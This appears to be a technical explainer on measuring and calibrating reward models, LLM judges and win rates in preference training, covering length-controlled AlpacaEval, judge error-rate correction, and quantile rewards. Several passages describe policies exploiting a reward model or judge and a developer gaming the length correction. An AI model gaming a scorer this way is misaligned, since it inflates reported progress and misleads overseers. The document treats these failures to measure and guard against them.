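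An earlier version of the benchmark, AlpacaFarm, limited answers to 300 tokens, and AlpacaEval raised the limit to 2,000. This changed the baseline's answers too, and according to the AlpacaEval documentation, the two sets of results are "not comparable". A developer who has saved an older model's answers can have the new judge compare them with the new baseline's answers, which puts the scores of old and new models on the same scale.

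### What length control assumes

AlpacaEval needed a length correction because its judge favored long answers. In a test by Dubois and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when asked to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when asked to be concise. People also tend to prefer longer answers. In AlpacaEval's data, always choosing the longer answer matched the majority of human raters 62.2% of the time, compared with 69.2% for a judge based on GPT-4.

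The correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For a model compared with a fixed baseline,

log odds of winning = θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψ · γ_x.

Here θ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline. The length difference between the two answers is d, and s is its standard deviation. Because tanh levels off, a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The coefficient φ measures how much length helps this model, γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x, and ψ is how strongly that difficulty affects the model. After the fit, Dubois and colleagues set d to 0 and average the predicted win probabilities over all instructions. This average estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

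With length control, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed prompts. Length control also changed rankings. An open model from Snorkel, whose answers were nearly twice as long as GPT-4's, led GPT-4 by 34.9% to 23.6% without length control but trailed it by 30.0% to 38.1% with it. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between win rates and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

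This method is appropriate only if we want to compare answers at equal length. If a longer answer wins because it includes a necessary warning, the correction may remove credit for that warning. The regression accounts only for length, so it treats a useful paragraph the same as padding.

Adjusting win rates for length also requires each model to have written some long and some short answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. If a model's answers are always twice as long as the baseline's, there is no data on how the model performs at equal length, so the estimate depends entirely on the assumed formula.

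A developer could also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the truncated answers' losses to their length. The full set had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large values of φ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

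Chatbot Arena adopted a similar correction. LMSYS (2024) added terms to its Bradley–Terry fit for length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Ratings with these terms measure something different from ratings without them, so they belong in separate series.

### The case for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate is the right basis for understanding preference learning, even though it depends on the opponent and judge. As the first section described, they prove that only win rate respects both the judge's preferences and how often the policy produces each response. Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy don't respect both, because they are measured on stored pairs of responses that the policy may almost never produce.

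Zhang and Ranganath then ask whether improving a training objective always improves the win rate, a property they call win rate-correspondence. An objective that directly maximizes win rate has it by definition. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and there is no KL penalty, reinforcement learning on a reward model also has it, but for the average log odds of winning rather than the ordinary win rate. Under the same conditions, the best policy is the same whichever opponent the developer chooses.

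DPO's objective doesn't have this property. One reason is the shift of probability to responses outside the stored pairs, described earlier. But the problem remains even if training always uses fresh responses from the current policy. In an example from the paper, the judge prefers the best of three responses to the middle one 90% of the time, and the middle one to the worst 60% of the time:

| | Starting policy | Policy P | Policy Q |
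|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Middle response | 50% | 60% | 0.1% |
| Worst response | 40% | 30% | 19.9% |
| DPO loss (β = 1) | 0.693 | 0.686 | 0.860 |
| Win rate against the starting policy | 50% | 51% | 78% |

Policy Q usually gives the best response, but its loss is higher than the starting policy's. DPO reads preferences from changes in probability, and Q has cut the middle response far more than the worst one. This implies a near-certain preference for the worst response over the middle one, which the loss penalizes heavily. (The last two rows follow from the stated probabilities, counting identical responses as a tie. The paper gives losses of 0.51 and 0.78 and win rates of 54% and 67% for P and Q, which point the same way.)

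Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of by loss. They also show that training on only the preferred responses has a limited effect. For example, if half of a model's responses always beat the other half, perfect training on the preferred responses gives a win rate of 62.5% against the original model. Always giving a response from the better half would give 75%.

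Having the right objective didn't guarantee better results in their experiments. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets, with several versions of the win-rate objective and four values of β. No version was consistently best, and replacing the learned reward model with the judge used for evaluation didn't reliably help. The reduction in loss during training predicted the win rate better than the choice of objective did. They suggest training with several random seeds, since the difficulty seems to be in optimizing the objective.

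Developers have good reasons not to rely on win rate alone. The theorem covers only evaluations based solely on preference data, and developers often have other evidence, such as whether code passes its tests. The theorem also doesn't specify how to weight the preference probabilities. Both the ordinary win rate and the average log odds of winning are therefore consistent with it, even when they rank two runs differently, as they did with runs A and B in the first section.

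Win rates are also a poor measure of how much better or worse a response is. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a choice between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is always mediocre. To choose well, we need to know how bad the catastrophe is. A policy that gives slightly better answers on 95% of prompts and dangerous ones on the other 5% can have a win rate of 95%.

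Kaufmann and colleagues propose learning the strength of preferences from signals such as how quickly a rater chose or how many raters agreed. In tests with simulated response times, their method needed 61% to 83% of the data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. AlpacaEval's documentation advises against using its automatic win rates in place of human evaluation for high-stakes decisions such as whether to release a model, partly because win rates don't measure the risks a model could pose.

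## What does calibration repair, and what does it leave?

Researchers use "calibration" for three repairs. One makes a reward model's predicted preference probabilities match how often people prefer each response. Another links two scales using anchor responses that both scorers have rated, much as exam boards compare two tests that share some questions. The third converts scores into an external label, such as a human rating or a verdict on whether an answer is correct. Further training of the policy can undo any of these repairs.

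### Matching predicted preferences to observed ones

Suppose a reward model predicts an 80% preference for one response in each of a thousand pairs. Its predictions are calibrated on those pairs if people choose that response about 800 times. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the predictions into bins, such as 70–80% and 80–90%, and calculates

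ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |observed share in bin b − average prediction in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Say 40% of the predictions average 70% and come true 60% of the time, while the other 60% average 90% and come true 75% of the time. The ECE is then 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 15 = 13 percentage points.

Preference datasets need an adjustment first. They record which response won, so if an evaluator uses only the winner's predicted probability, the observed win rate is 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026) therefore counts each pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels.

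In the example, the model is too confident by a constant factor. Under the Bradley–Terry model, predictions of 70% and 90% come from score gaps of 0.85 and 2.20. Dividing every gap by 2 turns them into predictions of 60% and 75%, and the ECE falls almost to zero. A developer can find the constant by minimizing the loss on a set of labeled pairs, as Gao and colleagues did to rescale their smaller reward models. Researchers call this temperature scaling, although it acts on the scorer's output and not on how the policy samples. Temperature scaling leaves the ranking unchanged and adjusts only how sharp the probabilities are, as *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes.

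The correction can be large. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested four language models as content moderators and found fitted constants between 5.7 and 8.1. Dividing the log odds by 5.9 turns a stated probability of 99% into about 69%. On held-out examples, the ECE fell from 12.5–19.8 points to 3.5–5.1. But a moderator that flags anything above 50% makes the same mistakes before and after the correction, because dividing the log odds by a constant never moves a probability across 50%.

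*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured the ECE of reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with four responses to each prompt, one of them correct. The researchers turned each model's four scores into probabilities of being the best response. Models with a lower ECE tended to be more accurate. This relationship was strongest on safety questions and on a category that tests whether a response stays on topic, and weakest on math and on following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that a model's confidence is a weaker guide to correctness in math because a small slip ruins an answer.

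The study didn't test rescaling, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between reward models would disappear if their scores were rescaled by a single constant. The benchmark has one correct response per prompt, so its expected calibration error (ECE) compares a model's confidence with how often its highest-scored response is correct, not with the share of people who would prefer that response.

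In their appendix, the probability is one response's score divided by the sum of all four scores. Bradley–Terry scores are log odds, so they should be exponentiated first, and the appendix may just omit that step. With scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the plain ratio gives the top response 40%, and adding 10 to every score lowers that to 28%. Exponentiating first gives 64% in both cases.

A low ECE can also come from the correction rather than the reward model. Peng and colleagues report an ECE of 2.76% for WildReward, but they calculated it after using half of the test data to fit a curve that converts score margins to probabilities. The result shows that the margins contain usable information about confidence, but not that the raw scores were calibrated.

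### What a low calibration error leaves open

In an earlier example, two reward models scored the same three responses (0, 1, 2) and (5, 8, 11). If people choose the better of two neighboring responses 73% of the time, the first model is already calibrated, and dividing the second model's scores by 3 calibrates it too. Its scores become 1.67, 2.67 and 3.67. The gaps between responses now match, but the second model still scores every response 1.67 points higher.

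No amount of preference data will remove that difference, because prompt offsets affect neither the predictions nor the ECE. A reward model can therefore be perfectly calibrated with any offsets.

Even after calibration, the unit may be right only on average across prompts. Suppose a model predicts 80% on every pair, and people agree with it 95% of the time on coding prompts and 65% on writing prompts. If the two kinds are equally common, the ECE is zero. An 80% prediction corresponds to a score gap of 1.39 points, but the observed agreement corresponds to log odds of 2.94 on coding prompts and 0.62 on writing prompts. The scores will therefore understate a run's improvement at coding and overstate its improvement at writing. Calculating the ECE separately for each kind of prompt would reveal this.

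Two calibrated models can still have different units, because label noise determines the unit of a model's scores. If crowd workers pick the better response in a pair 73% of the time and specialists pick it 90% of the time, a model calibrated to the crowd workers gives the pair a score gap of 1, while a model calibrated to the specialists gives it a gap of 2.2.

### Anchor responses

If two classes sit different exams, their average marks don't show which class is better, because one exam may be harder. If the exams share twenty questions, examiners can use the results on those questions to compare the classes and attribute the rest of the difference to the exams, a method test designers call equating.

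With reward models, the anchors are stored responses that both models score. Suppose two anchor responses to a prompt score 1 and 3 under reward model X, and 10 and 16 under reward model Y. The conversion that fits both is Y = 3X + 7, so a new response that scores 2.5 under X should score 14.5 under Y. Because offsets differ between prompts, each prompt needs at least one anchor of its own to set its offset. The scale factor, 3 in this example, can be estimated from all the prompts together if it is the same for every prompt.

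A straight line always fits two anchors exactly, so a developer needs a third to test the conversion. If the third anchor scores 2 under X, and the formula predicts 13 under Y but the actual score is 19, the two models score responses by different criteria, and no change of scale can reconcile them.

Gao and colleagues used the starting policy's responses as a common reference when they recentered their reward models. Subtracting a separate reference score for each prompt removes the prompt offsets, but it can also remove real differences in quality between prompts, as *Poolwise* found.

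Anchors also have to resemble the responses whose scores the developer wants to convert. If all the anchors come from the starting policy, they can't show how the two reward models score the new kinds of response that a trained policy writes.

### Why a nonlinear transformation needs a reference response

Some developers transform rewards before training, usually to reduce the payoff for pushing an already high score higher. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose the log-sigmoid-centered reward

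u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that people prefer the response to the reference, so u is the logarithm of that probability. It can never exceed 0.

The reference is necessary because the transform is a curve, which compresses the gap between two scores more when both are high. Without a reference, scores of 1 and 2 become −0.31 and −0.13, a gap of 0.19. A prompt offset of +5 would shrink that gap to about 0.002, and an offset of −5 would widen it to 0.97. With β = 1, training would multiply the odds of the better response by 2.6 under the −5 offset but barely change them under the +5 offset, although both sets of scores fit the preference data equally well. Subtracting the reference response's score before the transform cancels the offset, because every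 response to the same prompt has the same offset.

Wang and colleagues show how the transformation limits the reward for small improvements by comparing a response that beats the reference 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on raw rewards multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by 10, while training on transformed rewards multiplies them by 1.01. A learned reward model probably can't reliably tell two such responses apart, so the raw reward changes the policy a great deal on weak evidence.

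The transformation also helps when a developer adds rewards for different qualities, because raw rewards let a strength in one make up for a failure in the other:

| | Beats the helpfulness reference | Beats the harmlessness reference | Sum of raw rewards, measured from the references | Chance of beating both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Response 2 | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

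The raw sums are equal, so training on them would favor neither response. The transformed scores are logarithms of probabilities, so their sum is the logarithm of the product in the last column, and training on it favors response 1 by a factor of 1.8. This assumes that judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response.

Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the harmlessness reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting policy and used roughly the 85th percentile of their scores. They trained a small PaLM 2 model with raw rewards and with transformed rewards, at several penalty strengths. The transformed rewards gave a larger combined improvement at every KL level, and with raw rewards quality declined at high KL. One of the evaluators was trained on the same preference dataset as the reward models,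 so it may have shared some of their errors.

For comparing runs, the transformed reward has a clearer meaning than a raw one, but the runs must share their references, because a response can easily beat a canned refusal and still lose to the starting policy's better answers. The probabilities also need calibrating before anyone reads the transformed reward as a probability. A gap of 2 between the scores of a response and its reference means the response has an 88% chance of winning, but if the reward model's scores are three times too large, the gap becomes 6 and the chance appears to be 99.8%.

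### Tying scores to an external label

Neither anchors nor preference pairs show whether a response is good enough to use. For that, a developer needs labels on individual responses, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Platt scaling fits the curve

p = σ(a·r + b)

to these labels, where a sets the unit and b sets the zero. Isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls as the score rises, which needs more data but doesn't assume a particular shape.

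Here the constant b refers to something in the world, but the same b applies to all prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* points out that the same reward score can stand for different chances of quality on a coding question and a creative writing prompt, and that a single curve can't capture this. If 90% of recipe answers with a score of 2 are acceptable, but only 50% of legal answers with that score are, a curve fitted to an even mix gives 70% for both. Fixing this requires a separate labeled set for each kind of prompt.

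Developers can instead use the labels to train the reward model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains the model to rate responses marked good, normal and bad in separate ranges. Across four model sizes, this step lowered ranking accuracy on the original RewardBench by 0.2 to 2.4 points but raised the average on three other benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0. The researchers put more weight on the other three because some models may have seen RewardBench's questions in training.

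### Correcting a judge's error rates

A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts makes two kinds of mistake. Let α be the true share of responses with some property, such as being correct or being harmful. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of responses with the property that it counts as having it, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of responses without the property that it counts anyway. Adding the two groups gives

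observed rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Solving for α gives the correction:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply the formula to attack success rates, the share of attempts to get harmful behavior out of a system that a judge counts as successful. In their example, two systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both:

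| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Observed rate | 46% | 60% |

The true and false positive rates follow from the other three rows. The judge misses more of A's harmful responses and wrongly flags more of B's harmless ones, so B looks 14 points worse. The judge's overall accuracy for each system would not reveal this problem.

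Correcting each system's rate with the judge's error rates on that system gives 50% for both. But if someone measures the judge's errors only on system A and uses them for both systems, B's corrected rate is (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60, or 73%, and the false difference grows from 14 points to 23.

In practice, developers estimate the error rates from a sample with human labels, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. They used GPT-4.1 mini as a judge to estimate the win rates of six older models on Chatbot Arena, with human labels on a tenth of the comparisons. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar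 strength.

According to the paper, about 200 labels can bring the width of the interval below 10 points. But in that example the judge accepts 30% of the responses and its false positive rate is also 30%, so the corrected accuracy is 0 and the interval can't extend below it. For a true rate of 50% and system B's error rates from the table, the same formula with 200 labels gives a margin of about 9 points on either side, however many responses the judge has rated. If two policies each have 200 labels of their own, the margin on the difference between them is about 13 points.

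Using those 400 human labels without a judge would give a margin of about 10 points. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with the same error rates for good and bad responses must be right at least 85% of the time to be worth using, even in the most favorable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier.

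### Comparing policies with a calibrated judge

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use the judge's numerical score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. They had five policies answer 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1 nano, the cheap judge, scored every answer, and GPT-5 provided the labels, which would normally come from human raters. The method uses a small labeled sample of one policy's answers to fit a rising curve from the judge's score to the label, and can also take the answer's length into account. It then applies the curve to the scores of all five policies.

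| | Raw judge scores | Calibrated | Calibrated, with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies in the right order | 90.9% | 91.8% | 94.4% |

These are averages over many sample sizes and shares of labeled answers. Using all the prompts, with labels on 5% of the first policy's answers, the method ordered 99% of pairs correctly and cost $4.05, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 label everything. Most of the improvement in ranking came from including length. Four of the ten pairs involved a policy that the researchers had told to give bad, confusing answers, so those pairs should have been easy to order.

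Calibration did more for the estimates of each policy's quality, reducing their typical error by 72%, from 0.083 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. The raw scores' 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value, while the calibrated scores' intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The evidence that calibration helps is therefore stronger for estimating how good a policy is than for deciding which of two similar policies is better. GPT-5 supplied the labels, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge can reproduce an expensive one's scores, which may still differ from people's.

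### When training breaks the calibration

Reusing one policy's calibration for another can fail even if the judge and prompts stay the same. Landesberg and Narayan tested this by labeling some answers from each of the other policies. The calibration worked for three policies but greatly overrated the deliberately unhelpful one, by 0.31, though it still correctly ranked that policy last. In a separate test on code, GPT-4o mini overrated its own programs by 0.065 after calibration.

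Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where sharing a calibration reversed a comparison. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. Two judges graded both:

| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
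| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected, with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected, with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, with each model's own labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse, and its confidence intervals excluded zero under both judges. This happened because the correction divides by TPR − FPR, which Fiedler calls J. J is 0 for a judge that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect judge. For Qwen's answers, J was 0.38 and 0.53, but for Gemma's it was only 0.09 and 0.18. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Using separate error rates removed the confident wrong answer, but the intervals were then about 100 points wide.

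The last row uses PPI++, which averages a model's labels and then adjusts that average by the difference between the judge's verdicts on the labeled answers and on the rest. The method gives the verdicts little weight when the judge is poor. In biology, it put the right model ahead but overstated the lead.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. A large difference is a clear warning against using one correction for both models, but a small one isn't enough to make it safe. On math questions, where the two models were practically tied, the data were consistent with equal values of J, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero.

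Training can cause two problems. The first is that it changes how common good responses are. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, and half of the starting policy's responses are good. Of the responses the judge accepts, 75% are good, and of those it rejects, 12.5% are. If training raises the true share of good responses to 80% and the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge accepts 78% of the new responses. Applying the old percentages gives 0.78 × 75% + 0.22 × 12.5%, or 61%, so a real gain of 30 points looks like 11. The error-rate formula gives the correct 80%.

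Landesberg and Narayan saw the same effect in a test on preference pairs. About 51% of the labels in the test data were positive. When the share in the calibration sample was 30% or 70%, their method's estimates were off by 0.14, while the error-rate formula's were off by less than 0.007. When the shares matched, their method was much more precise than the formula.

A policy may also learn to produce bad responses that the judge accepts. Suppose the true share of good responses stays at 50%, but the judge's false positive rate rises from 30% to 50%. The judge now accepts 70% of responses, and correcting this with the old error rates gives an estimate of 67%. The policy appears to have gained 17 points, though it hasn't improved. No calculation on the judge's verdicts alone can distinguish this from real progress.

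### What to relabel, and what it costs

A developer who changes the judge can keep using the old human labels. Fiedler notes that running the new judge on the already labeled responses is enough. If the policy changes, people have to label some of the new policy's responses, because the old labels describe responses it may no longer write. The same applies to reward models, because reinforcement learning shifts the distribution of scores and can invalidate a curve fitted to an earlier checkpoint.

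Landesberg and Narayan suggest labeling 50 to 200 responses from each new policy and checking whether the calibrated scores are right on average. At their prices, checking the four other policies in their experiment would add $0.44 to $1.76. With human labels at an assumed $2 each, the original 250 labels would cost $500, and checking the other four policies would add $400 to $1,600.

A check of this size can catch a large failure like the 0.31 error, but not a small one. If the errors on single responses have a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin of error on their average is about 0.06 with 50 labels and 0.03 with 200. Two checkpoints that differ by 0.02 could both pass and still be ranked in the wrong order. The check also covers only the average error, so a policy could pass even if the judge overrates its answers to medical questions and underrates the rest.

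Checking every checkpoint is rarely practical. At 200 labels per checkpoint, a run with 47 checkpoints would need 9,400 labels. A developer can use the uncorrected judge to narrow the choice to two or three checkpoints and then collect labels for those, including at least one early checkpoint in case the judge overrates the later ones.

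## Do ranks and quantiles avoid the problem?

We can ignore offsets and units if we use only the order of the responses' scores. A quantile score does this by ranking each response among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt.

### A score that depends only on order

The quantile score of a response y is the share of the reference policy's responses to prompt x that score no higher than y:

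q(x, y) = P(r(x, z) ≤ r(x, y)), with z sampled from π_ref.

Now replace every score for the prompt by g(r), where g is any strictly increasing function. Since

g(r(x, z)) ≤ g(r(x, y)) exactly when r(x, z) ≤ r(x, y),

the same responses count as before, and q is unchanged. Adding an offset and multiplying by a positive number are both increasing functions, so neither affects q.

Suppose ten reference responses to a prompt score −2.0, −1.1, −0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8, 1.2, 1.9, 2.5 and 4.0. A new response that scores 1.5 is above seven of them, so its quantile score is 0.7. If we multiply every score by 3 and add 10, the new response scores 14.5 and is still above the same seven.

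The average of q over a policy's responses is the chance that a random response from the policy scores at least as high as a random one from the reference policy. This is the policy's win rate against the reference policy as judged by the reward model, except that q counts a tie as a full win instead of half. If the policy's responses in the example score 0.5, 1.5, 2.0 and 5.0, their quantile scores are 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.75. Comparing each of these four responses with each of the ten reference responses gives 30 wins out of 40, also 75%.

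If two runs share their prompts and reference policy, their mean quantile scores have the same zero and unit, even if their reward models differ. But the two reward models may rank responses by different criteria. Quantiles also don't prevent overoptimization, since a response that exploits a reward model's errors can get a quantile score of 1. And like centering, they remove real differences in response quality between prompts, because the reference policy's average is about 0.5 on every prompt.

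### Training on quantile scores

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use a quantile score that counts ties as half, which they call the calibrated reward. They wanted to train policies for use with a particular sampling procedure, such as best-of-n. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample 100 responses to each training prompt from the reference policy, score them, and use them to convert the reward model's scores to quantiles.
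2. Transform the quantiles to suit the procedure. For best-of-4 they use e^(10q), which makes a rise from 0.9 to 1.0 worth about 55 times as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.6, because best-of-4 discards all but the top response. For worst-of-4, where an attacker samples four responses and uses the most harmful, they use −e^(−10q), which gives most weight to avoiding the lowest quantiles.
3. Train the policy on the transformed quantiles with PPO and the usual KL penalty.

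The first step took about 29% of the total training time. With 100 samples, there is a 95% chance that every estimated quantile for a prompt is within 0.14 of its true value, and halving that error takes four times as many samples. Comparing checkpoints takes fewer samples per prompt, because most of the error cancels when we average over many prompts. With one reference response per prompt, each quantile score is 0 or 1, and the mean score is an ordinary win rate.

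The team trained a small PaLM 2 model on two sets of conversations, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, and on summaries of Reddit posts. Win rates were higher than the best competing method's by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries under best-of-4, and by up to 5% for harmlessness under worst-of-4. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference datasets, so it may have shared some of the training scorer's errors.

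Balashankar and colleagues also report that calibration made reward models more accurate on pairs designed to expose reliance on a misleading phrase. The improvement probably came from some difference in how they trained the calibrated models. Converting a fixed model's scores to quantiles can't have produced it, because they prove that the conversion never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt.

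Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO), use quantiles to solve a different problem. DPO needs pairs of responses so that Z(x) cancels. But if ties are rare, the reference policy's quantile scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. Z is then the same for all prompts and easy to calculate:

Z = ∫₀¹ e^(t/β) dt = β(e^(1/β) − 1).

QRPO can therefore train on single responses. It first samples and scores a few reference responses for each prompt, and uses them to find the quantile score of each training response. It then adjusts the policy to minimize the average of

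(q − β log Z − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))².

With β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so a perfectly trained policy raises the probability of responses above the 77th percentile and lowers the rest. Unlike in DPO, an implicit reward of 0 then corresponds to a known level of quality relative to the reference policy.

β also has the same meaning in every run, since the rewards always have the same unit. Balashankar and colleagues prove that, without ties, the optimal policy's win rate and KL divergence don't depend on the reward model or the reference policy. By their formulas, training on plain quantiles with β = 0.1 gives a win rate of 90% and a KL divergence of 1.3 nats, and β = 0.05 gives 95% and 2.0 nats. Real runs may stop short of these values.

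Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL, which trains on differences between reward scores. They trained 225 models with each method and chose the best ones on validation data. The first four rows show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, and the last shows the average share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems:

| Model and data | DPO | REBEL | SimPO | QRPO |
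|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 46.3% | 49.2% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 39.5% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 40.7% | 44.0% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 30.2% | 26.1% | 22.3% | 32.7% |

QRPO did best with Llama but nearly tied with SimPO on Mistral. The chat models needed only one reference response per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. More reference responses helped mainly when the training responses also came from the reference policy. When a stronger model had written the training responses, most of them outscored the reference responses, so extra reference responses added little information.

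### Ranking whole checkpoints

We can also use ranks to check whether two scorers agree about a set of checkpoints. Kendall's τ counts the pairs of checkpoints that both scorers put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Without ties, it equals

1 − 6 Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

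where d is the difference between a checkpoint's two ranks and n is the number of checkpoints. Both measures run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders.

Suppose the training scorer rates each of five checkpoints higher than the one before. A held-out scorer ranks the first four in the same order but puts the fifth last, because by then the policy has begun to exploit the training scorer. The two scorers order six pairs of checkpoints the same way and four pairs differently, so Kendall's τ is 0.2, and Spearman's correlation is 0. If the held-out scorer had only swapped the last two checkpoints, τ would be 0.8 and Spearman's correlation would be 0.9.

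With so few checkpoints, chance alone can produce some agreement. Two random rankings of five checkpoints have a τ of at least 0.2 about 41% of the time. Rank correlations also count a swap between two nearly equal checkpoints the same as a swap between a good one and a terrible one. They would therefore exaggerate the judges' disagreement about the nearly tied code models in Fetanat's study.

We can compare two training methods by the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a random run of one beats a random run of the other. If method A's three seeds score 61, 63 and 68 and method B's score 62, 66 and 67, B wins five of the nine pairings, or 56%. If A's best seed had scored 98 instead of 68, the result would still be 56%, even though A's mean would have risen from 64 to 74, above B's 65. One freak result therefore can't distort the comparison, but a real breakthrough can also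 be missed. As with win rates, A can be more likely than not to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A.

### Does ranking accuracy predict the result of training?

A reward model's accuracy on preference pairs also depends only on the order of its scores, which makes it easy to compare between models. Developers would like to use it to choose a reward model before paying for a full training run.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested this for their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. They used each of nine reward models to pick preferred and rejected responses to the same 8,000 prompts, then trained a Llama 8B model with DPO on each set of choices. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the models' responses. The trained models' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model. Four of the nine rated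 slightly below the original, though within the margin of error.

Accuracy on pairs labeled by people predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of about 0.77. Using each reward model's accuracy on its weaker kinds of prompt, instead of its average accuracy, raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

They had also checked how well each reward model ranked twenty chat models, comparing its ranking with people's using Kendall's τ and Spearman's correlation. These measures had almost no correlation with training results. One reward model agreed with people on only 67% of individual pairs, but its ranking of the twenty models had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with theirs, because its mistakes on single pairs mostly canceled over thousands of comparisons. DPO trains on single pairs, so a reward model that ranks finished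 models well may still be a poor guide for training.

With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, so the best one's correlation is probably partly due to luck.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models in both best-of-n sampling and PPO. Guessing would score about 25% on the benchmark. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated (0.87) with performance when each model picked the best of 16 responses from a fixed policy.

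The benchmark predicted the results of PPO much less well. The team used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Four of them show the pattern:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on the policy's own starting model | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
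| Same starting model, trained too aggressively | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same starting model, trained on reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the policy, while one that scored 23 points lower raised the policy's average by 6 points. Among reward models built from the same model family as the policy and trained on similar prompts, those scoring from about 50 to 69 all led to nearly the same PPO result. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks, including Preference Proxy Evaluations. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model, instead of using the reward model itself.

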